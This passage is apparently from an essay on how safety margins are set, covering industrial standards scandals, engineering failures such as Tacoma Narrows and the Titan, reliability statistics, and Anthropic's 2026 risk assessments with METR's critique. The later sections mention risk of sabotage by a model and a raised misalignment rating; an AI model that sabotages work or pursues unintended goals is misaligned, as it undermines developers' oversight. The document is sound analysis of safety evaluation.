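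Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. ASME replied in June 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays, but the reply also confirmed the intent of the first letter and included a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* covered the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly, without discovering that James had helped write the original question. James revealed this to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value.

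The Supreme Court held ASME liable even though James and Hardin had not acted for its benefit. The majority reasoned that customers had relied on ASME's reputation, and that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. Justice Powell dissented, saying it was unfair to expose a nonprofit society to crippling damages over one fraudulent answer when it answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about this code alone. But nobody knows how many of the other answers were biased. ASME had investigated this one and missed the fraud, which came to light only because a competitor complained and a Senate subcommittee asked questions.

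A second case concerned the National Electrical Code, which is published by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, and adopted as law by many states and cities. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. In 1978 a maker of plastic conduit asked the NFPA to allow its product too, and in December 1979 the responsible expert panel agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

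Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* reports that Allied paid the membership dues and expenses of 155 people, including employees and sales agents, and that the proposal lost by four votes. It would have passed if five of those people had not attended.

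A jury awarded the plastic company $3.8 million. The trial judge overturned the verdict, reasoning that Allied was in effect lobbying lawmakers, which antitrust law permits. An appeals court reversed that ruling, and the US Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). Allied had followed the letter of the NFPA's rules, but the Court held that this was no defence if the rules failed to stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result. A company may still give a committee accurate evidence that a rival's product is dangerous, and the government accepted in its brief that this would generally be lawful.

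In both cases financial interests made a standard stricter, at least for the competitor, so these cases are poor evidence that self-interest makes safety margins too small. The history of chemical limits is more relevant to that question.

### Limits for chemicals in workplace air

A threshold limit value is the concentration of a chemical in workplace air that nearly all workers can supposedly breathe day after day without harm. A committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private organization despite its name, began issuing lists of these values in 1946. After Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, almost the entire 1968 list became legally enforceable in the United States. Many other countries also used the values.

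Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed the committee's published reasons for its limits on just under 600 chemicals. The committee had relied heavily on unpublished information from companies for 89 of the chemicals and entirely on such information for another 15, together more than a sixth of the total. Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of far less than half of this material. They had to use some judgment about which information was important, and they accepted that other experts would have produced a slightly different list of such chemicals.

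Some of the evidence was very weak. To support its limit for zinc stearate, the committee cited many years of experience in the rubber industry without ill effects, but the company that supplied this information later said that nobody had done an organized study of the workers. For an iron compound, the committee reported that six rats survived a DuPont study but left out that all six had shrunken testicles. Castleman and Ziem couldn't tell whether DuPont had told the committee about this.

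Company employees also helped to write the limits. A Dow toxicologist joined the committee as an industry liaison in 1970, and a DuPont hygienist followed in 1972. According to minutes from 1972 to 1976, the committee gave company representatives the main responsibility for reviewing their own firms' major products. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and longtime member, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than those they used in their own plants. The limit for ethylene glycol had surprised him because volunteers sitting still had found that concentration intolerable within minutes or even seconds.

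The committee's best defence for using company data was that it had no other source. Before the 1970s, government hygienists had little access to factories, and universities relied on industry for research money and jobs for their students. Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist who chaired the committee, argued in 1969 that companies alone were responsible for producing data on their own products, and called the chemical industry's data on new substances "pathetic". Company data can also be correct, and Castleman and Ziem's count doesn't show how many of the 104 limits were too high.

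Even accurate data can mislead a committee if companies choose when to send them. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo that describes reporting data as particularly important where the company thought an exposure limit was too low. Suppose five limits are too low and five are too high. If companies report only on the five that are too low, the committee will raise five limits and lower none, even though every report was true.

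Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested the limits against the human studies that the committee had cited in 1976, using 158 pairs of figures for exposure and ill effects. Most of the studies had found ill effects where exposure was at or below the limit. The limits correlated poorly with harm but strongly with the concentrations measured in the studies, which suggests that the committee often set limits at levels factories were already achieving. The members may not have felt biased, because people who work with industry every day can easily see a level it can't reach as unreasonable.

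Egilman and Reinert conclude in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that the asbestos limit was known to be inadequate when it was first proposed. The committee adopted it in 1946 and kept it through 1970. By 1964 nearly half of asbestos insulation workers, whose average exposure was roughly at the limit, were dying of cancer or lung disease caused by their work.

### Grenfell Tower

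A fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread quickly up the outside of the building through combustible cladding. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry found that manufacturers of the cladding and insulation had systematically misled the market, and that the bodies that tested and certified their products had failed to stop them.

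Celotex made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. In early 2014 a wall containing its insulation failed a large fire test at the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory privatized in 1997. For a second test, Celotex added fire-resistant boards in critical places, and the wall passed. The laboratory's report didn't mention the boards, and Celotex marketed the insulation for use on tall buildings. The inquiry found the laboratory complicit. It also criticized the British Board of Agrément, which issued certificates for building products, as too willing to accommodate the manufacturers who were its customers.

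Both bodies needed manufacturers' business, so their financial interests matched their loyalty to clients. But the government had failed too. In a test it commissioned in 2001, panels similar to Grenfell's burned violently, and it neither published the result nor tightened its guidance. Public control alone would therefore not have been enough.

In 2018 the British government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall residential buildings in England, and a 2022 law created a Building Safety Regulator within the Health and Safety Executive. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but refused to let it test and certify products, arguing that combining the roles would create a new conflict of interest. The Building Safety Regulator moved to a separate body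 in January 2026, as a first step towards the single regulator.

### When private standards do better

Scandals show that private standards can go badly wrong, but not whether public standards are usually better. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) compared the two directly on four subjects for which both a private organization and a government agency had written standards: grain elevators, woodstoves, aviation fire safety and gas space heaters.

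The public standards were generally stricter, but they were also more likely to go too far. Agencies were more willing to require unproven technology and set early deadlines. They tended to act late, often after a disaster, and to write a single standard that they never revised. Private organizations usually acted earlier and kept adjusting their standards as they learned, which is an advantage because even a sound standard can become wrong as products change.

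Private standards were sometimes surprisingly strict. Cheit found several groups within the private sector that argued for safety, and suggested that a private body might go further than its members wanted because a strict standard can reduce the cost of lawsuits and insurance or persuade the government not to write its own. Professional pride can matter too. In an earlier study of home-appliance makers that Cheit cites, the trade association's staff obtained stricter standards than the member companies would have chosen.

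The private standards also had typical weaknesses. Few committees had genuine consumer representatives, although public proceedings weren't necessarily better. Private committees were reluctant to address how consumers misuse products, or to interfere with decisions traditionally left to managers. Cheit thought such differences between private and public standards arose partly because engineers dominate most private organizations while lawyers play a leading role in government, and partly because different laws apply to each.

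Cheit's four pairs of cases are evidence against assuming that a private standard must be weak. They can't show which system is better overall, and Cheit didn't claim that they could. A private committee seems most useful for a familiar product that needs frequent small revisions, and least reliable where safety would require its members to change how they run their businesses.

### What the remedies can do

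Many standards bodies have rules to stop any one interest from dominating a committee. A typical rule sorts members into groups such as manufacturers, users and regulators, and limits each group's share of the seats. This makes it harder for one industry to outvote everyone else, but a rule that covers only the expert panel wouldn't have stopped Allied, which won its vote at a general meeting. Even on a balanced committee, a consumer group's seat may go unfilled because the group can't afford to attend. Some organizations have paid such groups to take part.

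Liability gives an organization a reason to supervise its members, as the Supreme Court intended in the Hydrolevel case. But Cheit found that worries about lawsuits also helped explain why private committees left some provisions vague, moved others into an appendix and avoided certain new technologies.

Licensing gives engineers a reason to refuse to help a client cheat, because they could lose their licence. But most American states don't require a licence for engineers who work for manufacturers, so licensing does little to restrain many of the people who write product standards. It also can't correct an outlook that engineers share with the licensing board.

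Stronger evidence supports separating the tester from the client. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the separation alone. Outside evaluation of AI models raises the same question of who chooses and pays the tester.

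### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, requires companies to reduce the risks of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, until the remaining risk is "acceptable". It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed standards, and they assigned the work to a committee called JTC 21. If the Commission endorses the standards, the law will presume that a company that follows them complies with the requirements they cover. The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate code of practice.

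CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified, mostly through LinkedIn, 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, or 55 percent together. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

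The sample is incomplete. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission put the membership at more than 200. If it were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39 to 68 percent, depending on who the missing 57 people were. But the Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority.

Counting members may also understate a large company's influence. National standards bodies, not individual members, vote on the drafts, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Under a balance rule based on nationality, they would count as seven separate views. The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the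 environment, but these groups have no vote.

The campaigners also described a dispute over how to define risk. Large technology companies wanted the committee to adopt an existing international standard for managing AI. That standard defines risk as risk to the organization, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits. The committee decided to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where the AI Act required, but the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The dispute is evidence that industry put pressure on the committee and that the committee resisted it.

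The committee's secretariat didn't answer the request for a membership list. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than nonprofit groups. He had published an unusually detailed summary of the committee's work in response to public interest. The European Commission argued that highly technical standards need industry's knowledge, and that far more experts in law and fundamental rights were taking part than in other work on product safety. Both points are reasonable, but technical knowledge doesn't settle how much discrimination by a hiring system is acceptable.

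Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked how many members represented industry, consultancies, public authorities and civil society. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers, and that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. It will assess the final versions with its own experts before endorsing them.

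The standards were still unfinished at the time of that reply. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new timetable that strictly limits the time for resolving comments but is subject to regular updates. Anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during the public consultation, but groups with few staff may struggle to keep up. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, academics who already knew that the standards would miss their August deadline propose that the Commission write its own specifications through a more open process. A public body would then decide what "acceptable" means.

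## What judgment can do when a technology is new

Even an honest committee can set a bad safety margin if nobody has yet seen the technology fail. Engineers learn from experience how large a margin should be and which quantity needs one. The aircraft safety factor of 1.5 helps against heavy loads and thin parts, but a new design may fail in some other way that extra strength barely affects. Engineers working on a new design also lack the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought people need to develop reliable intuition.

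### A bridge outside its designers' experience

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a proven type of bridge with new proportions. Clark Eldridge, an engineer for Washington State, first designed a conventional suspension bridge with trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck, at an estimated cost of $11 million. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022), federal officials apparently found this too expensive, and the state hired Leon Moisseiff, who had consulted on the George Washington and Golden Gate bridges. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid girders only 8 feet deep and lengthened the main span from 2,600 to 2,800 feet. Federal funding came to $6.4 million.

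Eldridge's main span was 104 times as long as its trusses were deep. Moisseiff's was 350 times as long as its girders were deep, compared with 168 times for the Golden Gate Bridge, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2018). Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, a way of calculating how the cables and deck of a suspension bridge share a load. The theory showed, correctly, that the cables of a long, heavy bridge carry much of the traffic load, so the deck needs less stiffening. But designers used it for traffic and for the steady sideways push of the wind, and hardly considered that wind could make a deck heave or twist.

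Three engineers reviewed the design in August 1938 and expressed "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff", though they had no time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses. They noted that the bridge's narrowness was unprecedented, said it should cause no concern, and thought the span could safely be even longer. A fourth reviewer, T. L. Condon, admitted he was unqualified to check such a design but recommended that the state consider widening the bridge. The state kept Moisseiff's proportions over Eldridge's objections. The reviewers were mostly judging Moisseiff's reputation, although he had never before been the chief structural engineer of a suspension bridge.

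The deck began to move in the wind during construction. After the bridge opened in July 1940, drivers saw oncoming cars disappear behind waves in the road. A newspaper that had interviewed Eldridge reported that the bouncing was harmless, because the design covered the strain "with a large factor of safety". This may well have been true of the up-and-down motion, which investigators later found had done no apparent structural damage. But on 7 November a band on the north cable slipped, and the deck started to twist. The twisting changed the flow of air around the deck so that the wind twisted it further, and about an hour later most of the main span fell.

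A safety factor against steady wind says little about this kind of failure. Steady wind pressure rises with the square of the wind's speed. Suppose a bridge can just withstand the steady push of a 100-mile-an-hour wind. In the 42-mile-an-hour wind at Tacoma, its safety factor would be

$\left(\dfrac{100}{42}\right)^2 \approx 5.7$,

and it could still twist itself apart. The government's investigators, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, concluded that the real bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind.

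They also thought the federal agencies had been entirely justified in trusting the consultants' reputation. Othmar Ammann was not a detached judge of this, because he had worked extensively with Moisseiff. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* quotes Ammann's view that when a structure enters "new fields of magnitude", neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide. He thought engineers then have to rely largely on judgment and accept any failures as "a price for human progress".

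That is too forgiving in this case, because wind had wrecked suspension bridges in the 19th century, and that experience was relevant. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, leading designers of the 1930s blamed those failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. It also reports that bridge engineers who have studied Eldridge's design believe it would still be standing. Eldridge doesn't seem to have understood the danger any better than Moisseiff did, but staying close to proven proportions would have protected the bridge, though it would have cost over $4 million more by the estimates of the time.

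### The *Titan* submersible

OceanGate, an American company, took people to the wreck of the *Titanic* in the *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Nobody had used carbon fibre for a deep-diving submersible before, and its layers can separate under pressure, which engineers call delamination. OceanGate also operated the *Titan* without classification, in which an independent society checks a vessel's design and construction against the society's rules. On 18 June 2023 the *Titan* imploded during a dive, killing all five people on board, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) examined the causes, and the board's chair called the deaths preventable.

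OceanGate relied heavily on sensors to warn of trouble. Some detected the sound of cracking in the hull, while strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed under pressure. This approach resembles Peck's observational method. In 2022, on Dive 80, people on board heard a loud bang. Rush said the submersible had shifted in its frame, but according to the BBC's summary of the Coast Guard report, sensor data later showed that the noise was delamination.

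The strain gauges gave a second warning. An engineer from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, testified that four of the eight gauges read differently after the bang and that the change persisted from dive to dive. Good Morning America's *NTSB engineer says Titan submersible's carbon-fiber hull showed 'anomalies'* also reports that OceanGate's former engineering director described the change as a minor "shift". If the hull had only settled in its frame, it should have kept deforming much as before at any given depth, so a lasting change suggested that the hull itself had changed.

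The Coast Guard found that OceanGate should have analysed the data and acted on them during the 2022 expedition. According to Digital Engineering 24/7, the company took no action, did no preventive maintenance and stored the submersible badly until the next season. DW reports that the NTSB concluded OceanGate didn't know how strong the hull was because its testing was inadequate, and didn't know the hull was damaged because its analysis was flawed.

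Even a careful analyst would have struggled to judge how many dives the damaged hull had left, because there was no record of what such a hull's readings look like shortly before it collapses. OceanGate could have started one by putting a full-size hull through hundreds of pressure cycles with nobody inside. Boating NZ reports that Canadian investigators found the company had not done this, and that nobody had shown that either monitoring system would give enough warning to surface.

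The two disasters don't count equally against judgment. At Tacoma, some of the best bridge engineers in the country shared the mistake. The *Titan* is better evidence for listening to outside experts, since investigators found that Rush had ignored safety warnings, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*. But the board's chair also called for clear options for operators exploring ideas that existing rules don't cover, in a statement in Dawn's *US Coast Guard says Titan submersible’s design a primary factor in implosion*.

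### Why testing can't replace a long record

The *Titan* had made 13 successful dives to the *Titanic*, which may have seemed reassuring. Suppose each dive carries the same probability of failure, $p$, and the dives are independent. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is usually taken to be the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

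$(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so for small $p$, $\quad p \approx \dfrac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$.

For 13 dives, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 21 percent, so the record couldn't rule out a one-in-five chance of disaster on the next dive. Even that bound is too low for a hull that was accumulating damage, because its chance of failure was rising.

The same rule makes it impractical to prove very high reliability by testing. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one unit some 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would run for an average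 of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered several ways around the problem, including speeding up the tests. This could work for a program that receives only one input a day, because a computer could run through centuries of inputs in little over a year. It works badly for flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second and already uses much of its computer's capacity.

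Another approach was to extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers had removed the first bug and on fewer than 0.1 percent after they had removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

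A third approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, so that two correct versions can override a faulty one. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Suppose instead that they fail together once in 100,000 hours, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A year of testing would still have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of more than 300. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

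Engineers can learn more from testing many physical structures than from testing software, because they can overload a structure. A beam that holds twice its expected load gives some assurance that it will hold any smaller load of the same kind. Software has no obvious equivalent, since a program that handles a difficult input correctly may still fail on an easier one. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

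### How airliners became so reliable

Airliners seem to contradict this argument. American regulators require each safety-critical system to average more than a billion flight hours between failures, and airliners do fail extremely rarely. John Downer, who studies how experts assess technology, tries to explain this in *Rational Accidents* (2024). The publisher's summary describes jetliners as the one technology that demonstrably appears to achieve a reliability that should be impossible.

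Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that tests never reproduce the real world exactly. For example, regulators fire dead birds into running engines to see whether the engines survive, but experts still argue over the type, number and speed of the birds. A small mismatch between test and reality matters little if engineers want to show that a part survives 1,000 hours, but it could invalidate a claim that the part survives a billion hours.

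In Downer's view, regulators therefore depend less on tests than their paperwork suggests. They mostly look at how earlier airliners performed and check that the new one is not very different. This works because manufacturers change designs slowly and investigators study failures in great detail. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of the square windows, a weakness that pressure tests had missed. Manufacturers have used rounded windows ever since, and the lesson still applies because later airliners are so similar.

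If 5,000 airliners of one type each fly ten hours a day, they accumulate about 18 million hours a year. At that rate, it would take more than 160 years to demonstrate that a single system meets the billion-hour standard, which supports Downer. But if the aircraft has 100 critical systems that each meet the standard, the aircraft as a whole should suffer such a failure about once in ten million hours, and the fleet could demonstrate this in less than two years. Regulators can therefore learn fairly quickly whether their overall judgment was sound, even if they can't verify the figure for each system.

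Aviation has also adopted some major innovations without ruining its safety record. Manufacturers replaced mechanical links between the pilot and the wings with electronic ones, known as fly-by-wire, and replaced metal with composites. Downer replies that air forces had already used both for decades. This is reasonable, but fighters and airliners differ in structure and use, so engineers still had to judge how much of the military experience applied. They probably relied more on tests and theory than Downer's account implies.

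Concorde was a much bigger departure. It flew at over twice the speed of other airliners, which required new wings, alloys and landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash in 2000. Downer considers this record at least ten times worse than that of conventional jets. But one crash is weak evidence of the true rate, since even at one crash per million flights, Concorde would have had about a 5 percent chance of at least one. A firmer conclusion is that engineers had learned much less from Concorde's 24 years without a fatal crash than they would have from the same period with a common airliner.

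The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of a familiar aircraft, yet two crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, blames avoidable design shortcomings and a decline in Boeing's engineering culture. Downer also points out that regulators can demand less scrutiny for a "light modification" than for a new design, but can never define the term perfectly. Changing designs slowly therefore works only if someone recognizes which small changes matter.

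Nuclear reactors have changed more from one design to the next than aircraft have, and there are far fewer of them. About 400 were operating in 2011. If all 400 had been identical and had run for 60 years without a meltdown, the 3/$n$ rule would show only that the rate was probably below one in 8,000 per reactor-year. That would not be enough to confirm the rate of one in 20,000 that the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated in 1975. Downer concludes that reactor regulators have to depend on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to.

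### Building the first one

Engineers have several ways to make up for part of the track record that a new technology lacks. Suppose a company wants to build a deep-diving submersible from a new material.

Its engineers could start by using established mechanics to calculate the stresses in the hull. The theory is most useful if they also list the effects it leaves out and ask whether the new shape, depth or material will increase any of them. Moisseiff's reviewers used deflection theory to dismiss the bridge's unusual width, when they should have asked what else might change with it.

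They could then test the parts: samples of the material, the glued joints and the windows. Testing parts costs little, and old parts may come with long service records. But this evidence can miss failures that arise when parts interact. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing life-critical computer systems so that few components interact, and in simple ways, because otherwise nobody can accurately analyse the reliability of the whole system. A submersible's designers could likewise choose a plain hull with few joints over a more efficient one that is hard to analyse.

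Testing a full-size prototype is the best way to find failures that theory and component tests have missed. If a hull survived 300 pressure cycles, the 3/$n$ rule would put its failure rate below about 1 percent per dive. That isn't safe enough for passengers, so the engineers should keep testing until the hull breaks. If several hulls all lasted between 400 and 600 cycles, the company could retire each working hull after 40. It would also have sensor readings from hulls that were about to fail. For bridges, testing a scale model can reveal some of these failures, and the US government now requires wind-tunnel tests for the preliminary design of every bridge built with federal money.

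Extra margin helps if the new design fails in a familiar way but sooner than expected. For example, a thicker hull might compensate for weaker material. Extra margin helps less with a new kind of failure and can even cause one, perhaps because thicker layers are harder to make without defects. A separate protection, such as a way to surface after the main controls fail, can protect against more unknown causes of failure, but it would not save people from an implosion.

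The company could also move in small steps, diving first to 500 metres, then to 1,000, and inspecting the hull each time. This helps only if the engineers measure what changes and stop at limits they set beforehand. Otherwise each success may just encourage the next step, as it did with suspension bridges.

Finally, the company can limit use. It can send the submersible down empty, then with a test pilot who understands the danger, and only later with passengers. This reduces the number of people at risk while the company gains experience, though it doesn't make the hull stronger. It also delays passenger service, and a company that needs ticket sales to survive has a strong reason to call the experimental stage finished.

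### Four levels of uncertainty

Each of these methods works better for some new technologies than for others. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, distinguish four regimes by whether a system exists and whether people can observe and test it.

| Regime | Main evidence | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
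| 1. The system exists and engineers can test it directly | Measurements, tests and experience of that system | The answer itself, within a stated tolerance |
| 2. The system exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | Tests over part of its range, similar systems, mature theories for extrapolating | Part of the answer, with explicit doubt about the rest |
| 3. The system doesn't exist yet but is of a known kind | Predecessors, components, mature theory, established practice | Whether the argument is reasonable given precedent and theory |
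| 4. The system is unprecedented, with no predecessors or mature theory | Analogies, historical rates of comparable changes, theoretical arguments | The quality of the reasoning and of the process that led people to agree |

An ordinary concrete beam belongs in the first regime and an airliner in service in the second. Most new safety-critical engineering starts in the third. Barrett and colleagues point out that licensing authorities in this regime routinely make high-stakes decisions about things nobody has built. Professionals there still have a good deal on which to base their judgment. The paper's example of the fourth regime is a future superintelligent AI. In that regime, experts can still criticize each other's arguments, but they can't check the arguments or the answer against experience, so if they agree, it may only be because they share the same assumptions.

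Deciding which regime a system belongs in also takes judgment. Moisseiff's reviewers treated the Tacoma bridge as a known kind of system, which was true of its cables and towers but not of how its deck would behave in the wind. The *Titan* was in the second regime by the time it carried passengers, since the hull existed and could be tested. Engineers could have tested it much further, so OceanGate's ignorance of the hull's strength was largely a choice.

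Barrett and colleagues recommend using system design, step-by-step development and gradual deployment to move a system from the third or fourth regime into the second. This approach is sensible if early failures are small enough to survive and learn from, as when a company crushes an empty hull in a test and builds another. If the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, engineers need good grounds for confidence before they start the trial.

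## How AI developers judge that a model is safe enough

Companies that build frontier AI decide several times a year whether a new model is safe enough to use and sell. Like the committees that write design codes, they choose their own safety limits and rely heavily on judgment to apply them, but they also make the product. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the easiest developer to study because it has published long explanations of its decisions and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, criticize them.

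### From thresholds to sign-off

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes how the company decided which safeguards it needed:

1. Anthropic set capability thresholds in advance. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company.
2. Specialist teams tested several versions of the model during training and counted the best score that any version achieved.
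3. The teams wrote up their findings, and another group inside the company looked for weaknesses in them.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who answers for the company's safety policy, made the decision.

Anthropic watches for models that can automate research because they might speed up AI progress so much that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk stop working.

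Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers all of the company's models, including those used only internally, and considers safeguards as well as abilities. The *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" and the risk from sabotage by a model as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. The summary of these ratings gives no probabilities.

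### A survey of 16 people

By February, Anthropic could no longer use its tests to show that its best model was too weak to replace a junior researcher. On one set of research tasks, the company had treated a score below 0.6 as a sign that a model was not yet at that level. The person who designed the tests chose that figure by judgment. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On another task, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, past the limit of 300, which represented about 40 hours of an expert's work. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated most of its automated tests, meaning that its scores were too high to rule anything out.

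High scores on short tasks don't show that a model can do a researcher's whole job, which includes managing vague projects that last for weeks. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey, asking 16 of its technical staff whether better tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

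Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

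Even if all 16 people had given the same answer at first, that would have been weak evidence. By the same calculation as for the *Titan*'s 13 successful dives, unanimity in a random sample of 16 couldn't rule out that about 17 percent of the technical staff disagreed.

The answer options were also coarse. The lowest was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of less than 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent had to give the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand. All 16 could have chosen "unlikely" while thinking the model had a substantial chance of crossing the threshold.

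Anthropic was open about much of this. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought that models could well cross it in the near future. It also prepared the kind of sabotage report that its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. That was a sensible precaution when nobody knew how large the margin was, but it is somewhat inconsistent with a rating of "very low".

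### Why METR agreed anyway

In April 2026 METR completed its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR accepted the rating but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to support it. It objected to the staff survey's small sample and coarse answers, and to the way Anthropic had presented the survey. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out. The most important question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which might have nudged staff towards a reassuring answer.

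The follow-up conversations could have skewed the result in the same direction, because Anthropic held them only with the people who had given worrying answers. If some of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, their mistakes stayed in the result. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

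METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had actually taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason to be cautious about people's impressions of their own productivity.

Setting the threshold at full automation was another problem. If a model did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research, it would fall short of that threshold. It could still speed up AI progress enough to cause the dangers that worried Anthropic.

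METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It had run its own tests on the model, and the public had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

Anthropic's judgment was probably right, but people could be confident of that only after the model had been in use for a while, which is too late for a company that has to decide before release.

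### The August report and METR's reviews

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the 186-page document, says two risk ratings rose. The rating for misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend, went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its safeguards. The earlier rating had apparently assumed protection that was partly missing.

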